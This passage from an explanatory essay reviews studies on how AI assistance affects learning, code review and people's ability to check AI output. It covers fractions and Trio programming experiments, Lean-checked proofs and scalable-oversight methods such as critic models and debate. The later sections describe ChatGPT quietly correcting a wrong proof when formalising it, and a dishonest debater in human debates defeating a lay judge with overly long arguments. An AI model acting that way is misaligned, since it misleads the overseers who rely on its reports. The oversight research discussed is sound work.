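| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

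The desirable difficulties account fits the fraction problems fairly well. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied right answers from the assistant would rarely have had a mistake to learn from. The account fits the reading questions less well, because five questions are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, with or without AI. People who had used AI may simply have tried less hard. In all three experiments, they skipped more problems, and this difference was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers, working alone starts to feel slow. They tested people immediately, so they couldn't tell whether this feeling lasts until the next day.

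In the second experiment, people with the assistant also reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people without AI, and skipped 5%.

This doesn't prove that asking for hints protects people, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the last problems. That was 12 percentage points more than the group that never had AI, although neither group had any help from it. Presumably people who were good at fractions, or enjoyed them, were more likely to ignore the assistant. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but a test of three easy problems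 can't measure ability well.

Still, the random assignment puts some limit on this explanation. If the assistant made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, then the whole average loss of 6 points came from the 61% who wanted answers, and they must have lost an average of about 10 points. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get answers or hints, as Bastani and colleagues did with their classes.

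### When students learn more with AI

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Some students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes think this explains only a modest part of the gain.

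The difference from the Turkish results may come from what the AI took over. On the Turkish exam, pupils had to carry out the same procedures that the chatbot had carried out for them in practice. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, and the students in their AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The most common use of ChatGPT was to have it explain something. AI seems to have relieved these students of some work that the test didn't measure, leaving more time for work that it did. (Melumad and Yun's experiments, in which people learned less from a chatbot's summaries than from web links, show that this doesn't always happen.)

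### Homework outside the laboratory

Experiments can't show how students use AI on their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics program, for effects of AI. The records don't show whether a student used AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move things on the screen. A general change in students or teaching should affect both kinds of problem, whereas AI should mainly affect word problems.

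In simplified form, their model of the average time that students spent on a topic is

log(time) = topic effect + calendar effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

where β measures how fast word problems drifted away from graph problems. Among college students β was −0.0284, which means that relative time on word problems fell by about 2.8% every quarter. Over 11 quarters this adds up to about 27%, since e to the power of 11 × −0.0284 is 0.73. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and there was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

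To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers examined 12.2 million responses from a test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI when they could.

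The evidence that students learned less is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. Over the 11 quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to a graph problem, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall would lower a student's chance of being right from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%, which would raise a 60% chance to about 74%.

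The two changes could have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern. AI could have raised unsupervised scores while something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic school closures, made word problems harder for students working alone. The researchers also couldn't follow individual students from their practice to a later test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and FutureEd reports that the study has not yet been peer reviewed. The study is good evidence that students' habits have changed, but its evidence about what they know is only suggestive.

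Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) report a much larger loss, based on 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese pupils. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The Decoder reports that the loss was about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for at least five hours.

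These pupils chose when to start using AI, so other things may have changed at the same time. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example that children might both turn to AI and do worse at school when their parents leave to work elsewhere. PPC Land gives the 20% fall as 1.4 standard deviations, about seven times the loss in Turkey. Such a large difference is a reason to suspect that AI didn't cause the whole fall, although pupils who use AI for all their homework could well lose more than pupils who use it in four lessons.

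### Solving a problem and checking an answer

Exams like these measure whether people can solve problems, and checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Suppose a chatbot gives 2x − 3y + 9 = 0 as the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil who couldn't have found the right equation can still substitute x = −2 and y = 3, get −4 instead of 0, and reject the answer. She only needs to know that the coordinates of a point on a line satisfy its equation.

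If the chatbot gives 2x − y + 7 = 0, the same check still gives 0, but the answer is wrong because this line has a slope of 2 and so isn't parallel to the first one. To catch this mistake, the pupil has to know how to find a slope, which she would have practised by solving the problem herself. Lower exam scores therefore suggest that pupils would also become worse at checking answers, though probably more so for some mistakes than for others.

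None of these studies gave people wrong solutions after practice and asked them to find the errors. Bastani and colleagues' analysis of the chatbot's mistakes comes closest, but it shows what pupils accepted while they had the chatbot, not what they could have caught after weeks of using it. The next section describes an experiment with programmers that included error-finding questions.

A year-long study in the journal *SAGE Open* recorded how often students checked AI answers, though apparently not how well. Afisha Daily, a Russian magazine, reports that the researchers followed 90 master's students in education who used tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek for group assignments. Over the year, the students as a whole copied finished answers less and more often asked the AI to compare solutions or check claims. But the share of interactions in which low achievers checked and reworked the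 AI's answers fell from 33.2% to 8.9%, while high achievers kept evaluating the answers critically.

This is consistent with the idea that people who know less gradually give up checking because it takes them more effort. But the study had no group without AI, and the weaker students may have lost interest in the course as well as in checking. Afisha Daily mentions that some of them stopped engaging actively with the tools.

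### What has worked so far

Hints have the best support among the remedies, but the results depend on what they are compared with. In Turkey, hints did no better than a textbook. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

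Another remedy is to make learners attempt a problem before they see the answer. Gregory Kestin and his colleagues instructed an AI physics tutor at Harvard to encourage this, according to The Hechinger Report. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that in their experiment, students who used the tutor learned more than students in an active-learning class. But the tutor also kept its replies short and revealed only one step at a time, so the result doesn't show how much the attempts contributed.

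*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a way to change what learners asked for without withholding any help. Its 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test alone. Between practice problems, some saw a message that described how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills, and prompted them to think about how well they understood the method. The message cut the odds of requesting a complete answer by 53% and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by 51%. This would raise a 60% chance of solving a test problem to about 69%.

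The researchers also tried rewarding learners for relying less on the AI. A correct answer earned 10 points if the learner had used only general guidance or no AI, 5 if the AI had given an intermediate result, and 1 if it had given the complete answer. The points had no detectable effect on requests or test results. Perhaps learners didn't care about points, while the message told them something they hadn't noticed. That explanation would fit the Turkish pupils, who didn't realise that the open chatbot had left them worse prepared.

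This kind of feedback may also work better outside a classroom. The same paper reviews earlier research which found that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people get around the restrictions when they can. In the Turkish school, staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website. But a pupil at home who gets only a hint can paste the problem into a different chatbot and get the full solution in seconds.

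## Programmers learning a new library

The mathematics studies measured whether pupils could solve problems alone, not whether they could find a mistake in somebody else's solution. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second ability in 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program works on other tasks while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

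Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but Shen and Tamkin had also told them to finish the programs as fast as they could.

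People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not, or about 50% compared with 65%. Shen and Tamkin call the gap 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. They show confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, but their reported effect size of 0.738 standard deviations implies a 95% interval for the gap of about 1 to 7 points, so the true loss could be small or very large.

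The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot. But everyone with AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

### Finding the bug

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain mistakes in code. A typical mistake with Trio is to leave out the word "await". A timer needs the instruction `await trio.sleep(1)` to pause for a second. Without "await", Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, so the timer runs too fast. The line still looks like an instruction to wait, so someone who doesn't know how Trio works has little reason to question it.

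These questions are closer to checking AI output than anything in the mathematics studies. People knew that the code contained a mistake, so those who missed it probably couldn't find it and weren't just careless.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they had more bugs to fix. The median person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median person with AI, and many of the extra errors involved the ideas behind Trio. This explanation fits the claim that people build knowledge by doing the work. The gap between the groups was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does, so AI may harm people's ability to follow code less than their ability to debug it. Both conclusions are tentative because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and each type had only a few questions.

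### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
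| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This compares the better half of one group with the whole of the other, so it doesn't show that asking for explanations cancels out the harm. People also chose how to use the chatbot. The four who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, but they may have been struggling from the start. People who typed out the chatbot's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which counts against the popular advice to type it out.

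Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, shows how much such comparisons depend on who is in them. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and looked for signs of AI use, such as more solutions that worked at the first attempt. Some users who had joined since AI became available later competed in the ICPC, a university programming contest that bans it. Among them, those whose practice had shifted more towards these signs tended to do better without AI. Yao's explanation is that people who let AI replace their practice rarely qualify, so most contestants use it to practise better. If so, the contestants' results are a poor guide to how AI affects the average user.

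### Criticism and a partial replication

Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little to gain from a finding that they harm learning, and DevClass (2026) credits it for publicising the result. The finding that people can use AI and still learn suits the company better. Anthropic mentions its own learning modes when discussing that finding, but acknowledges that the analysis of the six patterns doesn't establish cause and effect.

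Tom Smykowski, quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, so the experiment is evidence of never-skilling rather than deskilling. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later or what they would learn from using Trio every day at work.

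Another limitation is that Shen and Tamkin tested a chatbot in a side panel, while many programmers now use agents that edit code directly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm, and the closest thing to a replication supports this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets. The students then answered questions about the code they had submitted.

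Students with the agent built more accurate pages but understood them much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They lost most of their early lead when they later had to add features without the agent. Among students who had used the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so accuracy no longer indicated who was competent to check the code.

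The exception was questions that showed students a piece of their code and asked how the page would behave after a particular change. Using the agent did not clearly lower scores on these questions. People may still be able to reason about a few lines that someone puts in front of them, and the harder part of checking may be knowing which lines to look at. *(Im)Paired Programming* had no group without AI, so it can't show how much students would have understood working alone.

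### What checking code involves

Debugging is only part of checking code. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a function (a small, reusable piece of program) that calculates a single dose of paracetamol for a child at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The chatbot writes:

```python
def dose_mg(weight_kg):
    return 15 * weight_kg
```

A person checking this would first read it to see that it multiplies a weight in kilograms by 15. She would then predict the result for a particular case. For example, a child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 300 milligrams.

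Next she would run tests. A test is a line of code that runs the function and compares the result with an answer that somebody has supplied:

```python
assert dose_mg(10) == 150
assert dose_mg(20) == 300
assert dose_mg(40) == 600
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But for a 15-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms, the function gives 1,200 milligrams, which is above the usual single-dose maximum of 1,000. Nobody tested this case because people tend to imagine a small child when asked to think of one. The mistake is a missing limit, so nothing in the code looks wrong. A programmer who understands every symbol could approve the function, but a pharmacist who has never programmed would object as soon as she saw the 1,200-milligram dose.

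She would also have to judge the design: how the parts of a program fit together and how easily someone could misuse them. This function accepts any number, so if the hospital's web form sends it a weight in pounds, a child of 44 pounds (20 kilograms) will get 660 milligrams instead of 300. The tests still pass, because the function and the form each work as intended.

Finally, she would consider security, for example whether a stranger could change the weight in a child's record. Tests usually check that a program does what it should, so they can miss unintended behavior that an attacker could use. Such problems can last. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites an analysis by Yue Liu and others of more than 300,000 code changes written by AI. More than 15% introduced at least one quality problem, and nearly a quarter of those problems were still there long afterwards.

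### What tests can replace

Once the pharmacist has said that the answer for 80 kilograms should be 1,000, a computer can check that case after every change to the program. The person running the test doesn't need to know pharmacy or Python. Programmers can also test general rules, such as that no dose may exceed 1,000 milligrams. A computer can try the function on ten thousand random weights and report any that break the rule. Tests like these can spare programmers a lot of rereading and remembering.

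But someone has to know the rule. A user who doesn't know it could ask the chatbot to write the tests, and a good model may well think of the maximum dose. If it left the limit out of the function, though, it is more likely to leave it out of the tests as well, much as two chatbots may repeat the same myth. (Even a formal proof, which can cover every possible weight, shows only that the function obeys the rules somebody wrote down.)

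Tests also catch mistakes less reliably in asynchronous code than in many other kinds of code. A mistake may show up only when two replies arrive in an unusual order, so a program can pass the same test a thousand times and later fail. Someone who understands how Trio switches between tasks may see the problem by reading the code. The AI group's poor debugging scores are therefore more worrying than they would be for a library whose mistakes always show up in tests.

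### Twice as much code to review

Programmers at companies usually submit their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a shared program. A colleague normally reviews each request before anyone merges it into the program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined what happens to this system when AI makes code much faster to write. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that output per engineer should double within a year.

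Ten months later it had. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company labelled about 90% of all requests as written by AI. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that AI itself raised each developer's output by about half. Meanwhile, review became thinner:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
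| Requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, stayed about the same, falling slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would have had to undo much more code if AI had been adding a lot that broke things immediately. After merging AI-written code, they were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

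A flat revert rate doesn't show that the code was as good as before, because people revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 2 in every 100 changes used to be faulty, and developers soon noticed and reverted one of them. If 4 in 100 are now faulty and developers still notice and revert only one, the revert rate is the same, but three faulty changes remain in the program instead of one. These numbers are invented, but the company's reviewers did comment on a smaller share of the code. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new.

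The revert rate also misses security holes that nobody has found yet and code that will be difficult to change in three years. And it is weak evidence about the loss of skill, because many of these developers presumably learned to program before they had AI and may have been relying on knowledge that later developers won't have.

It is unclear how typical the company is. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project reviews almost all the code it merges. Both could be true if a few very busy projects account for most of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Their review rate for code with no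 trace of AI held steady at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted code was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Reviewers did write fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which may mean they were reading less closely.

### Programmers gave up assembly language too

Programmers have lost an important skill before without obvious harm. Many early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out each small step the machine takes, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another. Compilers now translate more readable languages into machine instructions. Most programmers today can't read assembly, yet software has become far more capable. By this argument, knowing Trio, or even Python, may soon matter as little as knowing assembly does now, and the loss of skill that Shen and Tamkin measured would not be a problem.

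*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, offers some support for this. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. They still asked about business rules and the overall design. That looks like the earlier move to a higher level, although most of the juniors thought they were learning less deeply.

The comparison with compilers is limited because a compiler starts from an exact description. The rules of a programming language define what each program means, so a translation is either right or wrong. Experts can find a compiler's mistakes and correct them for everyone. A request for a function that calculates a child's dose leaves open what the function should do if the child weighs 80 kilograms. The chatbot has to supply that detail, and no set of rules determines whether it is correct.

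Compilers also normally produce the same instructions every time they are given the same program and settings. Millions of people have in effect tested the compiler that a programmer uses today. A chatbot may write a different function each time someone asks, so one user's good result is weaker evidence that the next user's will be good. This difference matters less than the first, because a function without a maximum dose would be wrong even if the chatbot gave it to everyone.

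Programmers who gave up assembly could also still read their own source code. When a compiled program misbehaves, its programmer corrects that code and compiles it again. Someone who can't read the Python that a chatbot wrote can only go back to a vague request in English. Compiler writers and some security researchers also still read assembly, and other programmers depend on them, much as Hardwig's layperson depends on doctors.

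The comparison could become more accurate if people learned to give AI exact requirements and had reliable ways to check that the code met them. The pharmacist might then never need to learn Python, but she would still need to know that a single dose shouldn't exceed 1,000 milligrams, or she wouldn't think to include that limit in the requirements.

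## Machine-checked proofs and checking without competence

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand. Checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, and the person checking needn't know how anyone found the numbers. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes an instant. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check.

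If most AI answers came with a check like this, people could catch errors without domain knowledge, and losing that knowledge would matter much less. But many don't. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject gibberish, but checking whether a coherent summary is accurate may require reading the book, and perhaps knowing something about its subject.

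Some writers on AI safety argue that people overestimate how often checking is easy because they have the wrong problems in mind. Sudoku and factoring, for example, belong to a large class of problems called NP. This class consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. One simple program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It has stopped for every number that anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will.

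A customer who needs a program that stops could refuse any program she isn't sure will stop. She would reject some good programs, but she could use others instead. She could also ask for a proof that the program stops, written so that her own computer can check it. Mathematicians can now ask AI for proofs that a computer can check.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Anyone who wants to leave a gap in a proof has to write the word "sorry" there, and Lean then flags the theorem as incomplete. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry". A careful user also has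 Lean list the axioms a proof relies on, in case someone has added one to make the theorem provable.

None of this takes any knowledge of the mathematics. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company noze admits it has "no standing" to comment on the results, but it could still discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed them.

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them the unedited work of a model that the public can't yet use. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is providing Lean versions of many of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean version. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The company claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases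 of another 27%.

A 199-page manuscript argues that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The statement of this theorem in Lean is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a library that many mathematicians share. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. A number theorist can therefore become confident that the theorem is true by reading nine lines instead of 199 pages.

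This is an exception to the premise that finding errors takes domain knowledge. Nobody has to follow the long argument to know that its Lean version is free of errors. But someone still has to understand the nine lines, which takes some knowledge of the field.

### Proving the wrong thing

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 does (1 + 2 + 3). Nobody knows whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, and its Lean file defines the term like this:

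```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n
```

Under this definition, n is perfect if its divisors add up to n. The definition is wrong, though it looks right, because `n.divisors` in Mathlib includes n itself. It should have used `n.properDivisors`, which leaves n out. Any n greater than 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n, which already add up to n + 1, so it can't be perfect under the wrong definition. The ancient problem then has a one-line solution, and the kernel would accept it.

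A person can catch this mistake by trying the definition on 6, whose divisors add up to 12 if 6 itself is counted. The arithmetic is easy, but the person has to know that 6 should be perfect, just as the pharmacist had to know the right dose for a patient of 80 kilograms. Research mathematics is harder to check this way, because a statement may depend on dozens of definitions and few people know good examples to try. Mathematicians probably learn such examples partly by proving theorems themselves, work that AI is beginning to take over. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

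A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A student who took this as approval of his own proof would go on believing the wrong factorisation.

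Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One bound in the paper depends on four extra derivatives of a function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), but the closest bound in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different form in Lean and is proved by a different argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

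The theorem may still be true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but not yet on every step of the 166-page paper. They read proofs partly to reuse the methods, and anyone who reused the four-derivative bound would be relying on a claim that Lean had never checked.

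Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important. The Navier–Stokes proof covers a fluid with an external force acting on it. The official wording of the problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without such a force, as IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Lean could have confirmed that the proofs were correct, but not whether they had been published before.

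### The results without a formal proof

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that, less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found them in an internal audit.

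Lean would catch a sign error. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the proofs lack formal verification, which worries him. OpenAI itself warns that such results may have flaws.

A few of these may be easy to check anyway. About a fifth of the 372 results are counterexamples, and some counterexamples take only arithmetic to confirm. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians refuted him by finding with a computer that

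27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

and anyone with a good calculator can confirm this. But many modern counterexamples are complicated objects, and it takes a long proof to show that they have the right properties.

For the rest, experts have to read the papers, which isn't easy. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said he would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Others were more positive, including Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

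An earlier case suggests caution about OpenAI's own assessment of such proofs. In February 2026 the company published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, acknowledging in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, it thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

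OpenAI has since asked for more expert help. In late October it announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow certain computations must be. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group that will explain the result. The company has also given a 1,147-page proof in theoretical physics to five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

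### Clever people with web access

Outside mathematics, few answers come with a formal proof, and people who don't know a subject usually have to search the web. David Rein and colleagues measured how well such people do with *GPQA*, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. Highly skilled people from other fields, many of them scientists, could search the web freely but not ask a chatbot. They spent more than half an hour on a typical question and answered only 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

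The researchers paid extra for correct answers, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. Most of these people couldn't find the answer, or couldn't recognise it when they saw it. The result exaggerates the problem in one way, because the question writers tried to write questions that outsiders would fail. Most things people ask a chatbot are easier to look up.

In 2023 the best model that Rein and colleagues tested, GPT-4, scored 39%. Since late 2025 the leading models have scored above 90% on the most carefully vetted 198 questions. An outsider can therefore now beat the specialists by copying, as the untaught pharmacology students beat taught students who had only Google. But a model that gets 92% of those questions right still gets about 16 wrong, and people who do little better than chance by themselves have no good way to tell which 16. (Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key,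 which only a specialist could establish.)

### Two AIs and a lay judge

AI systems could also criticise each other, with a person deciding which is right. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that if a model points out a possible bug, judging whether the bug is real is much easier than finding it. This is a good reply to the methotrexate example, since a critic that flagged the daily dose would have shown the careful nurse which line to look up.

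Bastounis and colleagues worked in a similar way. They told ChatGPT they were worried about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper, and in 3 minutes and 24 seconds it reported the difference between four derivatives and five. They then confirmed this from the paper and the code. But they had chosen the lemma themselves and knew enough to see that the chatbot was right.

When Lee asked ChatGPT about the October results, it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". A reader who doesn't know the relevant mathematics can't tell whether to believe the manuscript or the chatbot. Older models also had predictable biases when judging other models' answers. Huyen cites experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 favoured its own answers, and preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct ones half as long.

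Debate is meant to help by giving the judge both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations that a program had confirmed as genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

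These are large gains, but the human judges lacked only the story. They would have answered most questions easily with the text in front of them, so the debaters were giving information to people who already had the competence to use it. A patient deciding between two arguments about how the liver breaks down a drug may lack both the information and the competence.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this difference in 2024, using weaker AI models as the judges. The judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. Results were mixed on mathematics, programming and science questions, where the judges saw everything but were less able than the debaters. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judging disputed factual claims about COVID-19 did about 10% better after a debate between two AI advisers than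 after hearing from one. This is encouraging because the topic was medical, but laypeople can usually understand claims that circulate in public once someone shows them the evidence. Debate seems good at giving judges information they lack, but so far there is little evidence that it can make up for missing expertise.

Debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 suggest why. In these debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A lay judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection. This tactic fails in Lean because the kernel checks every step. But nobody has a comparable set of rules for medicine or law, where the steps depend on evidence and on what words mean.

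### Citations that nobody looked up

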